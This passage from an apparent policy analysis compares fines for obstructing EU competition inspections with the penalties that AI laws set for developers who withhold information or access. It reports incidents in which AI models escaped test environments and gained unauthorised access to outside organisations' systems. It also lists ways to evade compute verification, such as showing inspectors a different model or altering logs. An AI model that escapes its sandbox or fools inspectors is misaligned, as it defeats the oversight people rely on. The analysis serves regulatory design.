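Even if the law punishes a second cover-up, which hides the first, as severely as the first, raising both penalties can make the second more worthwhile. Sanchirico gives an example in which each penalty rises from $400,000 to $1 million. An offender can spend $1,000 on hiding the first cover-up, which lowers the chance of punishment for it by two percentage points but adds a one-point chance of punishment for the hiding. At the lower penalty, hiding reduces the expected penalty for the first cover-up by $8,000 and adds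 an expected penalty of $4,000 for the second, so the offender gains $3,000 after the $1,000 expense. At the higher penalty, those amounts are $20,000 and $10,000, and the gain is $9,000. To prevent this, the law would have to punish each further cover-up more severely than the last, and courts could hardly tell them apart.

The Commission's fines have a similar weakness. Deleting messages and giving inspectors a false answer about the deletion both fall under the 1% ceiling. The Commission counted IFF's silence about the deletion against the company, but only as one of several factors.

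Other economists have reached similar conclusions with formal models. Nussim and Tabbach (2009) show in *Deterrence and avoidance* that harsher punishment or more enforcement can increase crime when offenders can avoid detection. Tabbach and Nussim (2008) found in *Controlling Avoidance* that punishing avoidance afterwards may lead to more avoidance and more crime, because the punishment raises the benefits of avoidance as well as the penalty for it.

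These results show only what can happen. Sanchirico accepts that the overall effect on the second layer is uncertain, because a penalty that stops some people from destroying evidence also leaves fewer people with any destruction to hide. He wants to rely less on penalties for obstruction, not abolish them. Wiping a log without leaving traces takes skill and often the help of colleagues, so an employee who panics during an inspection is unlikely to manage it. The theory therefore seems most relevant to companies that plan their obstruction in advance.

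Tabbach argues in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance* that some avoidance may be worth tolerating, because it burdens offenders and can therefore replace punishments that cost society more, such as prison. This argument has little bearing on Commission inspections, because the punishment is a fine and deleting a chat takes almost no effort.

Obstruction fines can be worthwhile even if they don't reduce obstruction much. Sanchirico (2004), in *Evidence Tampering*, argues that rules against destroying evidence should be judged by how they affect everyday conduct, not only by whether courts discover the truth. A company that expects to be fined for its cover-up as well as its cartel has less reason to join the cartel. For the invented company, however, a fine at IFF's rate would add only €7.5 million to an expected cartel fine of €150 million, so the effect would be small.

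#### Would a discount for confessing help?

A discount for companies that report their own breaches could reduce the incentive to hide them. Sanchirico discusses a proposal by the economist Robert Innes, under which offenders who come forward pay slightly less than they would expect to pay by staying silent. At IFF's starting rate of 0.3%, the invented company's fine would be €30 million. If it had a 50% chance of paying that fine, the company would expect to pay €15 million by staying silent, so the discount would need to be a little over half.

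This works only if the company has nothing else to lose by confessing. If the confession lets inspectors restore the messages, the company gives up the €100 million it expected to save in the cartel case, and even cancelling the obstruction fine would not make up for that. The companies most likely to confess are those whose deleted messages were fairly harmless, or whose managers discovered an employee's deletion and do not want to be involved.

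There is similar evidence from a self-reporting programme at the US Environmental Protection Agency. Sanchirico cites his own study with Alexander Pfaff, which found that the violations companies disclosed were disproportionately minor. Companies may have admitted small violations to draw attention away from large ones.

### Four fines in twenty years

The Commission's record is too short to settle whether its fines deter obstruction. EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* reports that from May 2004 to August 2024 the Commission adopted 225 antitrust decisions that found an infringement or accepted commitments, and imposed fines of over €42 billion. Its four fines for obstructing inspections in the same period totaled €64.4 million, about 0.15% of that amount.

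Four fines could mean either that companies rarely obstruct inspections, perhaps because they fear the fines, or that inspectors rarely notice when they do. Undetected obstruction isn't counted, so clumsy attempts are probably overrepresented among the known cases. At EPH, the inspectors found the reopened account because one of them happened to try the password. A company that had copied the account, deleted a few emails and restored the inspectors' password might never have been caught.

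The order of the cases is also weak evidence on whether the fines deter obstruction. EPH, Suez and IFF all committed their breaches after the Commission had fined E.ON €38 million, so that fine did not deter everyone. But nobody knows how many other companies posted a guard or briefed their helpdesk because of it. The Commission's two most recent inspection fines concerned electronic data, not seals. That may be because companies have learned to protect seals, or because inspectors have fewer paper records to seal.

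Research on crime in general is only a rough guide. Sanchirico cites a review by Steven Levitt and Thomas Miles, who found that deterrence explains a substantial part of crime patterns, but far from all. He also cites Paul Robinson and John Darley, who found no general effect from the way legislators write criminal rules or sentencing policies, but allowed that changes in policing might have one. If that is also true of companies, changing how inspections work may do more good than changing the fine percentage in Article 23.

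#### How the main cases ended

If obstruction works, some main cases should collapse after it. The outcomes are consistent with this, but also with more innocent explanations.

The French water investigation, in which a Suez employee broke a seal, ended without any finding against the companies because, according to PYMNTS, the Commission had insufficient evidence. A company that destroyed evidence would hope for this outcome, but it would also be expected if there had been no cartel. Suez said the seal was broken by accident. The Commission had also inspected Veolia and Saur, so any evidence of an agreement between the three might have turned up in another company's files.

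On 28 February 2008, four weeks after the Commission fined E.ON for the broken seal, the company offered to sell its electricity transmission network and 4,800 megawatts of generating capacity, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes E.ON proposals for structural remedies to increase competition* (2008). On 26 November the Commission made E.ON's commitments binding and closed the investigation. Agence Europe (2008) reported that the commitments by then covered about 5,000 megawatts, a fifth of E.ON's capacity.

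The Commission had suspected E.ON of withholding electricity to raise prices and of favouring its own power stations when buying balancing energy, which keeps supply and demand on the grid equal. According to European Sources Online, these concerns fell under the ban on abuse of a dominant position. The Commission had ordered the 2006 inspection, however, because it suspected anti-competitive agreements. It may have found none, lacked the evidence to prove them, or decided that selling power stations would do more for competition than a fine. The public record doesn't show which, or whether any document from room G.505 would have made a difference.

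The Commission brought no competition case against EPH. It also inspected the Czech electricity company ČEZ in the same month as EPH, because it suspected ČEZ of keeping competitors out of the wholesale market. ČEZ later agreed to sell a power station, and the Commission closed that case in 2013 without finding an infringement, according to EuropaWire (2013). That outcome is weak evidence about EPH, because the diverted emails did not belong to ČEZ.

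None of the three companies that obstructed these inspections paid a fine for the suspected infringement. This doesn't show that the obstruction succeeded, because many inspections lead nowhere even when companies cooperate. A fair test would compare how often cases fail with and without obstruction, and three cases are too few for that. The outcomes do show why a separate obstruction fine is useful, since a surcharge on the main fine would have cost all three companies nothing.

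The investigations behind the two newest cases have not produced results to add to the comparison. The fragrance investigation was still open when the Commission fined IFF, and the Commission said in July 2026 that its main investigation of Temu was continuing alongside the obstruction case.

#### National fines under the same ceiling

National competition authorities also fine companies for obstruction, and some of their cases are more blatant than any in the Commission's record. In the Czech Republic, the managing directors of three small suppliers of metal products prevented an inspection altogether. The authority fined each company the legal maximum (CZK 300,000 or 1% of turnover), according to the Office for the Protection of Competition's *The Office Imposed Maximum Possible Fines for Obstruction of a Dawn Raid*. The fines totalled CZK 959,000, or roughly €40,000. Two of the companies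 accepted their fines, and the third, Marc, challenged its fine.

These companies were certain to be caught obstructing, because they had turned the officials away in person. Even so, if they faced a cartel fine of up to 10% of turnover, keeping the inspectors out would have been worthwhile as long as it cut the chance of that fine by more than 10 percentage points. Their motives are unknown, but the maximum penalty for a complete refusal looks low.

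Another Czech company, EGEM, promised inspectors in September 2019 that a manager would bring in the devices he used for work, but he never did. In *Manager of EGEM Did Not Fulfil the Obligation to Cooperate* (2021), the authority reports that its chairman upheld a fine of CZK 2.36 million. The fine was 0.1% of turnover, a tenth of the maximum, and the authority described it as in line with similar cases.

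Some fines are overturned on appeal. The Czech authority fined the appliance maker Beko CZK 13.65 million in 2023 for failing to block the mailboxes of self-employed sales agents who used its email domain. Beko had argued that the agents were responsible for their own compliance. The authority's chairman annulled the decision and cancelled the fine in July 2024, according to a note added to *BEKO Fined 13 Million for Obstructing the On-Site Inspection* (2023). Companies deciding whether to obstruct have to consider appeals too, because q covers the chance that the authority notices the breach, proves it and wins any appeal.

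### A higher main fine or a daily payment

The Commission could go back to punishing obstruction by increasing the fine in the main case. For the invented company, it could add at most €500 million, raising the cartel fine to the 10% ceiling of €1 billion. That increase is five times the maximum for a separate obstruction fine, but the company would pay it only if the Commission proved both the obstruction and the cartel.

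| Penalty for the invented company | Amount if it has to pay | Average cost of obstructing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fine at 0.15% of turnover | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| Separate fine at the 1% ceiling | €100 million | €50 million |
| Cartel fine doubled to the 10% ceiling | €500 million extra | €75 million |
| Separate fine at 2%, above the current ceiling | €200 million | €100 million |

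The third row assumes that the chance of proving the cartel is 30% whether or not the inspectors discover the obstruction. Even the largest possible increase in the cartel fine then has an expected cost below the €100 million the company expects to save. If the company destroyed so much evidence that the chance of a cartel fine fell to 10%, the expected cost of the increase would drop to €25 million, while the saving would rise to €200 million. A separate fine for obstruction avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on proving the cartel.

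Periodic penalty payments work better against a company that openly refuses to do something it still can, such as open a door or hand over a list of its IT systems. The Commission doesn't have to detect anything, and the amount owed grows for as long as the company refuses. At the full rate, the invented company would owe about €1.37 million a day, and after 73 days it would have lost the €100 million it hoped to save. That should be enough to make it comply, unless the evidence is worth much more than in the example or another country's law forbids it to comply.

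Daily payments cannot make a company hand over messages that no longer exist, and they could make deletion more attractive than open refusal. A company that refuses to unlock a phone owes more every day, while one that wipes the phone pays a single fine, and only if somebody can prove it. The daily payment and the fine therefore need to be set together.

### Deciding the case against a company that withholds evidence

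The Foreign Subsidies Regulation allows adverse inference. If a company withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the Commission can decide the case on the facts it has, and the result may be worse for the company than if it had cooperated. If the Commission proves that Temu obstructed its inspection and chooses to use this power, Temu could face a less favourable decision about its alleged subsidies as well as a fine.

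In the formula, an adverse inference raises p1, the chance of losing the main case after obstruction, just as a harder search by inspectors would. It can remove the reason for withholding the evidence. Its effect also grows with the stakes, because a company with more to lose in the main case loses more from the inference.

An American case shows the strength and limits of this sanction. An investor sued the bank Morgan Stanley for helping with a fraud at the Sunbeam Corporation, and a Florida court ordered the bank to produce its emails. According to Sanchirico, the bank stonewalled, so the court made it prove that it had not helped with the fraud. It continued to stonewall, even about documents that would have shown whether it was doing so. In 2005 the court told the jury to accept that the bank had helped with the fraud, leaving the jury to decide only whether the investor had been misled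 and harmed. The bank lost most of its defence, but the first, milder sanction had not changed its behaviour.

Sanchirico considers adverse inference weaker than it looks. Suppose losing a case costs $500,000 and the inference raises the chance of losing from 50% to 90%. The inference then costs the party $200,000 on average, which is less than the sum it was trying to avoid. The inference also applies only if somebody discovers that evidence is missing, which gives the party another reason to hide the gap. These are good objections to relying on adverse inference alone, but they are weaker when evidence is obviously missing, as when inspectors ask for an organisation chart and never receive it.

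The Commission could not simply adopt the same rule for cartels. The presumption of innocence applies to competition fines, and a broken seal is poor evidence that a company fixed prices, particularly if a cleaner might have broken it. Similarly, American courts may hold a party's silence against it in a civil case, but a judge in a criminal trial may not tell the jury to infer guilt from the defendant's silence. A limited version of the rule might be defensible in cartel cases. For example, if a company deliberately deleted its messages with a competitor, the Commission could accept the competitor's account of what they contained unless the company had evidence to the contrary.

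Adverse inference is better suited to subsidy cases, because the company knows what money it received and on what terms, and the Commission often has no other way to find out. But the inference is fair only if the company could have supplied the evidence. Whether it could have would be hard to decide for a subsidiary whose parent is subject to one of China's recent orders against cooperating with the Commission.

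### Prosecuting the person who destroys the evidence

Criminal law can punish employees who obstruct an investigation, which a fine on their company does not do. In the United States, obstruction of justice and perjury are crimes punishable by prison, and Congress broadened the definition of obstruction in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The following year, the US Sentencing Commission raised the recommended sentences, with the midpoint for a first offender rising from 13 to 18 months by Sanchirico's figures. The UK's Competition Act 1998 also makes it a crime to destroy documents that investigators have required someone to produce.

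Even a small chance of prison probably does more to deter an employee from deleting his messages than a large fine on his employer. A threat of prosecution also makes it riskier for a manager to ask a subordinate for help, because the subordinate may report the request instead. The director of EPH's subsidiary had his email diverted by asking the head of IT, who passed the order on to his staff. If each of them had faced prosecution, one might have refused.

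But prosecutors have to prove much more than the Commission does. Sanchirico describes three prominent convictions from the period after the Enron scandal. The businesswoman Martha Stewart spent five months in prison for obstruction and lying to investigators about a share sale. The Supreme Court overturned the second conviction, of Enron's auditor Arthur Andersen, in 2005 because the jury instructions had been too broad. In the third case, the banker Frank Quattrone had encouraged colleagues to "clean up those files". An appeals court faulted the jury instructions because they did not require proof that he corruptly intended to impede the investigations.

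In American law, too, it is usually not a crime to destroy documents under a routine policy when no particular investigation is in prospect. Sanchirico (2004) notes that critics of such rules expect people to respond by destroying evidence earlier. The EU rules have the same gap, because the duty to preserve evidence for an inspection begins when the company receives the inspection decision. If staff set their chats to disappear every evening, the messages may be gone before inspectors arrive, and the company may not face a fine for their deletion.

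Prosecution would suit deliberate destruction of evidence, such as the deletion at IFF. It would be far too harsh for the helpdesk employee at EPH who reset a password without knowing about the block. It could also make employees less willing to talk during an inspection, since anything they admitted might be used against them. The Commission cannot prosecute anyone, so the member states would have to create the offence and enforce it. A milder sanction would be a personal fine for employees who intentionally destroy evidence, with a ban on employers paying it for them.

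### Making obstruction less useful

The alternative to punishing obstruction more heavily is to reduce what a company gains by it. Sanchirico calls this the technological approach, although it also includes ordinary investigative tactics. A steering lock makes a car harder to steal, whatever the sentence for theft. Similarly, if an inspector copies a mailbox within minutes, deleting an email an hour later is less useful. This works even if nobody detects the cover-up, so it gives companies no additional reason to hide one.

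In the formula, halving the damage from obstruction has the same effect as doubling the fine for it. If inspectors worked so quickly that deleting messages lowered the invented company's chance of a cartel fine by 10 percentage points instead of 20, the expected gain would fall to €50 million, which equals the expected penalty at the existing 1% ceiling. At IFF's rate, however, inspectors would have to reduce the effect to 1.5 percentage points. The Commission would probably need both faster copying and higher fines for deliberate obstruction.

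Much of this is within the inspectors' control. The three-hour delay in changing the passwords at EPH left plenty of time to delete emails. Inspectors could first ask the company to block the accounts and copy the server, then check every few hours that the accounts are still blocked. They could also visit several suspected cartel members at the same time, so each company has to assume that the others' copies of the evidence will survive.

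Sanchirico warns that if a measure only makes concealment harder, some offenders will put more effort into it. Measures should aim to make that extra effort useless. If inspectors hold a second copy of the mailbox, for example, deleting emails on the company's server cannot alter that copy. A longer password doesn't offer this protection if an administrator can still reset it.

Tabbach and Nussim suggest another way to act before the evidence disappears, which is to make lawyers and accountants liable if they help a client avoid detection. Outside IT providers could be made liable too. The bank's IT department, which ran EPH's email, had little to gain from protecting EPH, yet it diverted the director's messages when he asked. If it had risked a fine of its own, it would have had a reason to check with the inspectors first. The liability would have to be limited to providers that had received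 the inspectors' instruction, or providers might refuse harmless requests and slow the inspection down. It also would not cover companies that run their own servers, or messages on an employee's phone.

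## What penalties do AI laws already set for refusing information or access?

The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission fine AI developers for withholding information. Fines for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, three times the ceiling for obstructing a competition inspection. The Commission can enter a developer's offices to investigate certain products built on a model, but not to investigate the model itself. In the United States, California and New York set penalties as fixed sums that would be negligible for a large developer.

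### Requests for information and access to models

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, normally begins with written questions. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it can ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires the developer to keep, and for any other information the Office needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. A developer's lawyers may send the reply, but the developer remains responsible if it is wrong or incomplete.

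If the answers to its information requests are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. *Article 92* of the AI Act also lets it evaluate the most powerful models to investigate EU-wide risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office must first consult the board of member states' representatives, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Office's powers as a sequence designed to escalate from information requests.

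Article 92 mentions access to source code and access through an API, the interface that lets outside software send questions to a model. The European Commission's more detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), also let officials demand the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. Officials can ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The developer must not impose technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation.

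The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. The log file at EPH helped the inspectors, but logs of a model evaluation could let the developer see which tests the evaluators were running and prepare the model for them. Without those logs, the evaluators will need their own records if the two sides later disagree about whether the access worked properly.

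### One ceiling for refusal and for the main breach

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models;
- fails to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested, such as reducing a risk;
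- fails to give access to a model for an evaluation.

Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for refusing to open a model to evaluators is the same as for the breach they might have found. Both are capped at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for either. Competition law has separate ceilings of 1% of turnover for obstruction and 10% for the cartel.

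The maximum fine is never less than €15 million, which matters for young companies. That sum is more than 3% of turnover for any developer with turnover below €500 million, and 15% for one with turnover of €100 million. If the maximum were only a percentage of turnover, it would be close to zero for a laboratory that had trained a powerful model but sold almost nothing.

Article 101 is less clear about whether the turnover of a whole corporate group counts. Competition fines depend on the turnover of the whole undertaking, whereas Article 101 refers to the turnover of the "providers" of the model and does not mention undertakings. If a subsidiary develops a model, its lawyers might argue that the parent's sales don't count. The Commission would probably reply that this reading would let a group shrink its maximum fine by moving its model into a small company, but no court has decided the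 question.

Article 101 also has no specific ground for fining the destruction of records. Deleting records after a request arrives would probably make the reply incomplete, but deleting them beforehand might break only a duty to keep documentation, if one covered them. The article mentions periodic penalty payments when it explains how to set amounts, but it does not set a daily rate or list the conduct that would trigger them. This omission is odd because daily payments are the best sanction for an open refusal.

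The Commission can also put pressure on a developer that refuses by ordering urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do this, it needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A developer might well fear a blocked launch more than a fine. But the developer may be withholding the evidence of danger that the Commission would need to act.

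Before fining a developer, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal request for information or access restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, as it can in competition cases.

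### Can officials enter a developer's offices?

Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 of the Act gives officials a right to enter premises when they investigate a general-purpose model. More broadly, the AI Office may take "the necessary actions" to monitor developers, according to SpringLex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions* (2024). That looks like a weak basis for a compulsory visit, because when EU law allows officials to enter a company's offices, it normally spells out what they can do inside and what a judge can check beforehand.

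The EU added such a provision in July 2026 for AI systems, but not for AI models. A system is the product that people use, such as a chatbot, and the model is the component that generates its answers. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes the AI Office responsible for most systems whose developer, or another company in the same undertaking, also made the model. ChatGPT appears to qualify, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its model. The AI Office also supervises AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Its new powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

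The new Article 75a is much like the rules on competition inspections. It lets officials enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, and its rules on police help and the national judge's limited review are much the same. Agence Europe described the inspection powers in a draft of the law as comparable to those in competition law.

The AI Office can already inspect an AI system remotely and order a company to retain any data needed to assess compliance, while the Commission's competition officials are still consulting on remote inspections and preservation orders. A retention order could fill the gap in Article 101 on deleted records, but only for AI systems.

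These inspectors may not have much to look for yet. The Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Until then, a visit would mostly concern prohibited uses, such as generating sexual images of real people without their consent, or transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content. Inspectors can also enter only premises in the EU, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. They could ask staff in a European office for data held in America, and the interim ruling against Nuctech suggests that EU judges would not readily excuse a refusal because the data is stored abroad.

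Under Article 75a, officials may use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act. The Act covers both chatbots and the models behind them, so this limit alone would not stop officials from using evidence about a model from an inspection about a chatbot. But they must tell the company the subject of the inspection when they carry it out. If the stated subject was the labelling of images and they copied training records, the company would have a good reason to object. The recitals to the amendment also warn the AI Office against using a general power to get around the limits on a specific one.

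### What obstructing one of these inspections would cost

The penalties for systems are more complicated than those for models. A company that fails to comply with a decision or measure under Article 75a can again be fined up to 3% or €15 million, under Article 99(4). For incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to a request, the maximum is 1% or €7.5 million, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* sets out. The Commission can also impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover to make a company submit to an inspection or answer questions fully.

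| | Competition inspections | AI Act: general-purpose models | AI Act: systems built on the developer's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to premises | Yes | No express power | Yes, in the EU |
| Ceiling for refusing information or access | 1% | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million |
| Ceiling for false or incomplete information | 1% | 3% or €15 million | 1% or €7.5 million |
| Ceiling for the main breach | 10% | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million; 7% or €35 million for prohibited practices |
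| Daily payments | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | No rate set | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |

The difference between the 3% and 1% fines for AI systems is hard to justify. A company that refuses to answer at least lets officials know that something is missing, but a misleading answer may convince them that they have what they need. Article 101 treats refusals and misleading answers alike, which seems more sensible.

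The drafting may also be challenged in court. Officials carrying out an inspection must tell the company about the fines in Article 99(5), which are capped at 1%, but a company that refused them entry would appear to risk 3%. Unlike Regulation 1/2003, the amendment also has no separate ground for fining a company that breaks a seal. The Commission could treat a broken seal as failure to comply with a measure, but a company might contest that, since E.ON's lawyers contested far smaller points.

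### The Commission's first questions to AI developers

The Commission began to use its new powers within weeks. By 26 August 2026 it had asked more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia for information about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission did not name the recipients, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

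The evaluation unit has only 36 people to check the answers, about one for each company questioned, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A false statement in a long technical reply could easily go unnoticed, whatever the maximum fine.

OpenAI and Anthropic have attracted the closest attention. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. Constantin (2026), summarising a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that the office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

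Now that the Commission has moved from accepting voluntary documents to making formal requests, developers could be fined up to 3% of turnover for incomplete replies. Article 101 penalises incomplete information only if the Commission asked for it under Article 91. In October Virkkunen said the Commission's requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. On security, the Commission asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

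On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The planned investigations concern the break-ins and the companies' handling of risk, not a refusal to cooperate. The Commission can use its investigative powers at any stage, so it could demand access to a model before opening a formal investigation.

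The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research activities and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers have questioned this. A third company, Google, said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

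This dispute also affects the duty to answer questions. The Commission can ask only for information it needs to assess compliance, so a developer might argue that it can withhold records of exempt research. But the exemption may depend on facts in those same records, such as whether customers were already using the model being tested, and the Commission needs enough information to decide whether the Act applies. A developer that disagreed would be safer answering and contesting the Commission's authority later, since a fine for refusing could be as large as the fine for the underlying breach.

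### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

American state laws on advanced AI rely mainly on what developers publish and report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.01% for one with revenue of $10 billion.

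SB 53 creates no inspectors and requires no audit, so a developer commits no offence simply by turning an outside evaluator away. The attorney general can still subpoena records under general state law. But SB 53 does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban is not limited to public statements, so it could plausibly cover lying to an evaluator in private.

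New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). When the governor signed the law, her office said the attorney general could sue developers for failing to submit required reports or for making false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These provisions do not make refusing an inspector entry an offence in itself.

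Illinois goes further than either. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. A developer that refused to admit any auditor would break this requirement, even without a separate offence of refusal. It is less clear whether misleading the auditor is a separate offence. A developer could withhold its most damaging test results and still receive a report that looks complete, and the audit requirement alone wouldn't catch this. The developer also has some influence over the auditor if it chooses and pays them.

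### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals would give a developer different reasons to cooperate.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A developer that withheld information would presumably have its approval delayed or denied, and so lose sales even without a separate fine. This would give companies a strong incentive to share information about models they want to sell, but a weak one for models they intend to use only internally. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could notice missing information sooner than officials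 writing from Washington. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also provide for evaluations but would set no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators would have fewer fixed rules to check companies against.

If any of these bills became law, employees who lied to the evaluators would risk prosecution under existing law. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to federal officials on a matter within their jurisdiction, normally punishable by up to five years in prison. Section 1001 does not cover a company's refusal to let officials in, so the bill itself would have to provide a penalty for that or the power to block the model.

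### Voluntary access for outside evaluators

Some developers already give outsiders more access than any American law requires. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

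Evaluators who work inside a company for months can learn things that an official would not know to ask about, such as a failed test mentioned over lunch. The Commission, by contrast, has to describe the information it wants in a formal request. Placing evaluators inside a company is also much quicker than setting up a legal investigation, and the company may speak more openly to people who cannot fine it.

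But if the company withdraws the access, the main sanction is damage to its reputation. The evaluators can say publicly that they have lost access, and customers, employees or investors may then trust the company less. That could hurt a company that presents itself as careful. It would hurt less if the company narrowed the access gradually or said it had to protect trade secrets, because outsiders could not tell a reasonable limit from an attempt to hide something. Evaluators who want to keep working inside the company also have a reason to temper their public complaints.

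Anthropic likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners. The comparison fits their daily work better than their legal position, since corruptly obstructing a federal bank examination is punishable by up to five years in prison. California's SB 53 could give the voluntary arrangements a little more force. It requires a large developer's framework to describe its approach to using outside assessors, and failing to follow the framework is a violation. A developer that promised access in its framework and then refused it could be fined up to $1 million. However, it could change the framework, provided it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

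## Would penalties tied to turnover stop AI developers from evading verification?

The AI Act's fines of up to 3% of turnover would probably persuade a large developer to brief its staff and keep its records in order. They seem much less likely to stop a developer from deliberately hiding something valuable, because a lead over rivals may be worth more than the fine. Some important laboratories may also have no turnover.

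### Four ways to evade verification

Suppose a law or treaty limits the computing power that a developer may use to train a model, and inspectors check compliance. A developer could hide a training run in an undeclared data centre. It could show inspectors a different model from the one it uses, such as an older, weaker version. It could alter its compute logs, which record what its chips did and when, to make one large training run look like many small jobs. Or it could break a seal on its hardware, for example to disconnect a monitoring device.

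Rules like those in competition law would cover most of this conduct. Altered logs are incomplete records, like the IFF phone from which messages had been deleted, and presenting the wrong model is a misleading answer. The law could protect a seal on a server as it did the seal on E.ON's door. An undeclared data centre is the hardest to cover, because inspectors cannot demand access to a building they do not know exists. They could fine the developer for leaving it off a list, but, as in the Eurofield case, they would need another source to discover the omission.

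A recent case shows how far people may go to fool inspectors, although it concerns smuggling rather than training. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers when the company's compliance team planned an inspection. They allegedly prepared the dummies again for Commerce Department officials.

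The replicas carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works and check people's identities against a list supplied in advance. One of the three defendants, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

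### Why the competition model is attractive

A maximum fine of 1% or 3% of turnover rises with a developer's sales without new legislation, whereas the fixed maximum of $1 million in California's SB 53 will matter less to the developer every year that its sales grow.

A separate obstruction offence that does not require proof of the main breach is especially useful in AI verification, because proving that a developer exceeded a training limit may require the logs it has altered or withheld.

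*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives another reason for a separate offence, although its argument is about AI regulation more generally. Regulators mainly require companies to design and run suitable governance systems. Even a good system can only reduce risk, so a severe penalty for an isolated failure is difficult to justify. But a developer can nearly always cooperate with inspectors by handing over a log or leaving a seal alone, so a severe penalty for failing to do so is easier to defend.

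Liability for negligence would stop a developer from excusing a missing log by saying an automatic process deleted it. It would also give the developer a reason to tell engineers and outside cloud providers about an inspection immediately, as the EPH case showed.

Finally, the company would be liable for its employees' actions. In the smuggling case, Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) says that the company is not a defendant, although Liaw was a senior vice president and a board member. The rule that made IFF liable for its employee would give a board a strong reason to monitor its executives. It would also be harsh on a company whose compliance team had been deceived, as prosecutors allege happened at Supermicro. A lower fine for a company that had made a real effort to catch the deception would be fairer than no liability.

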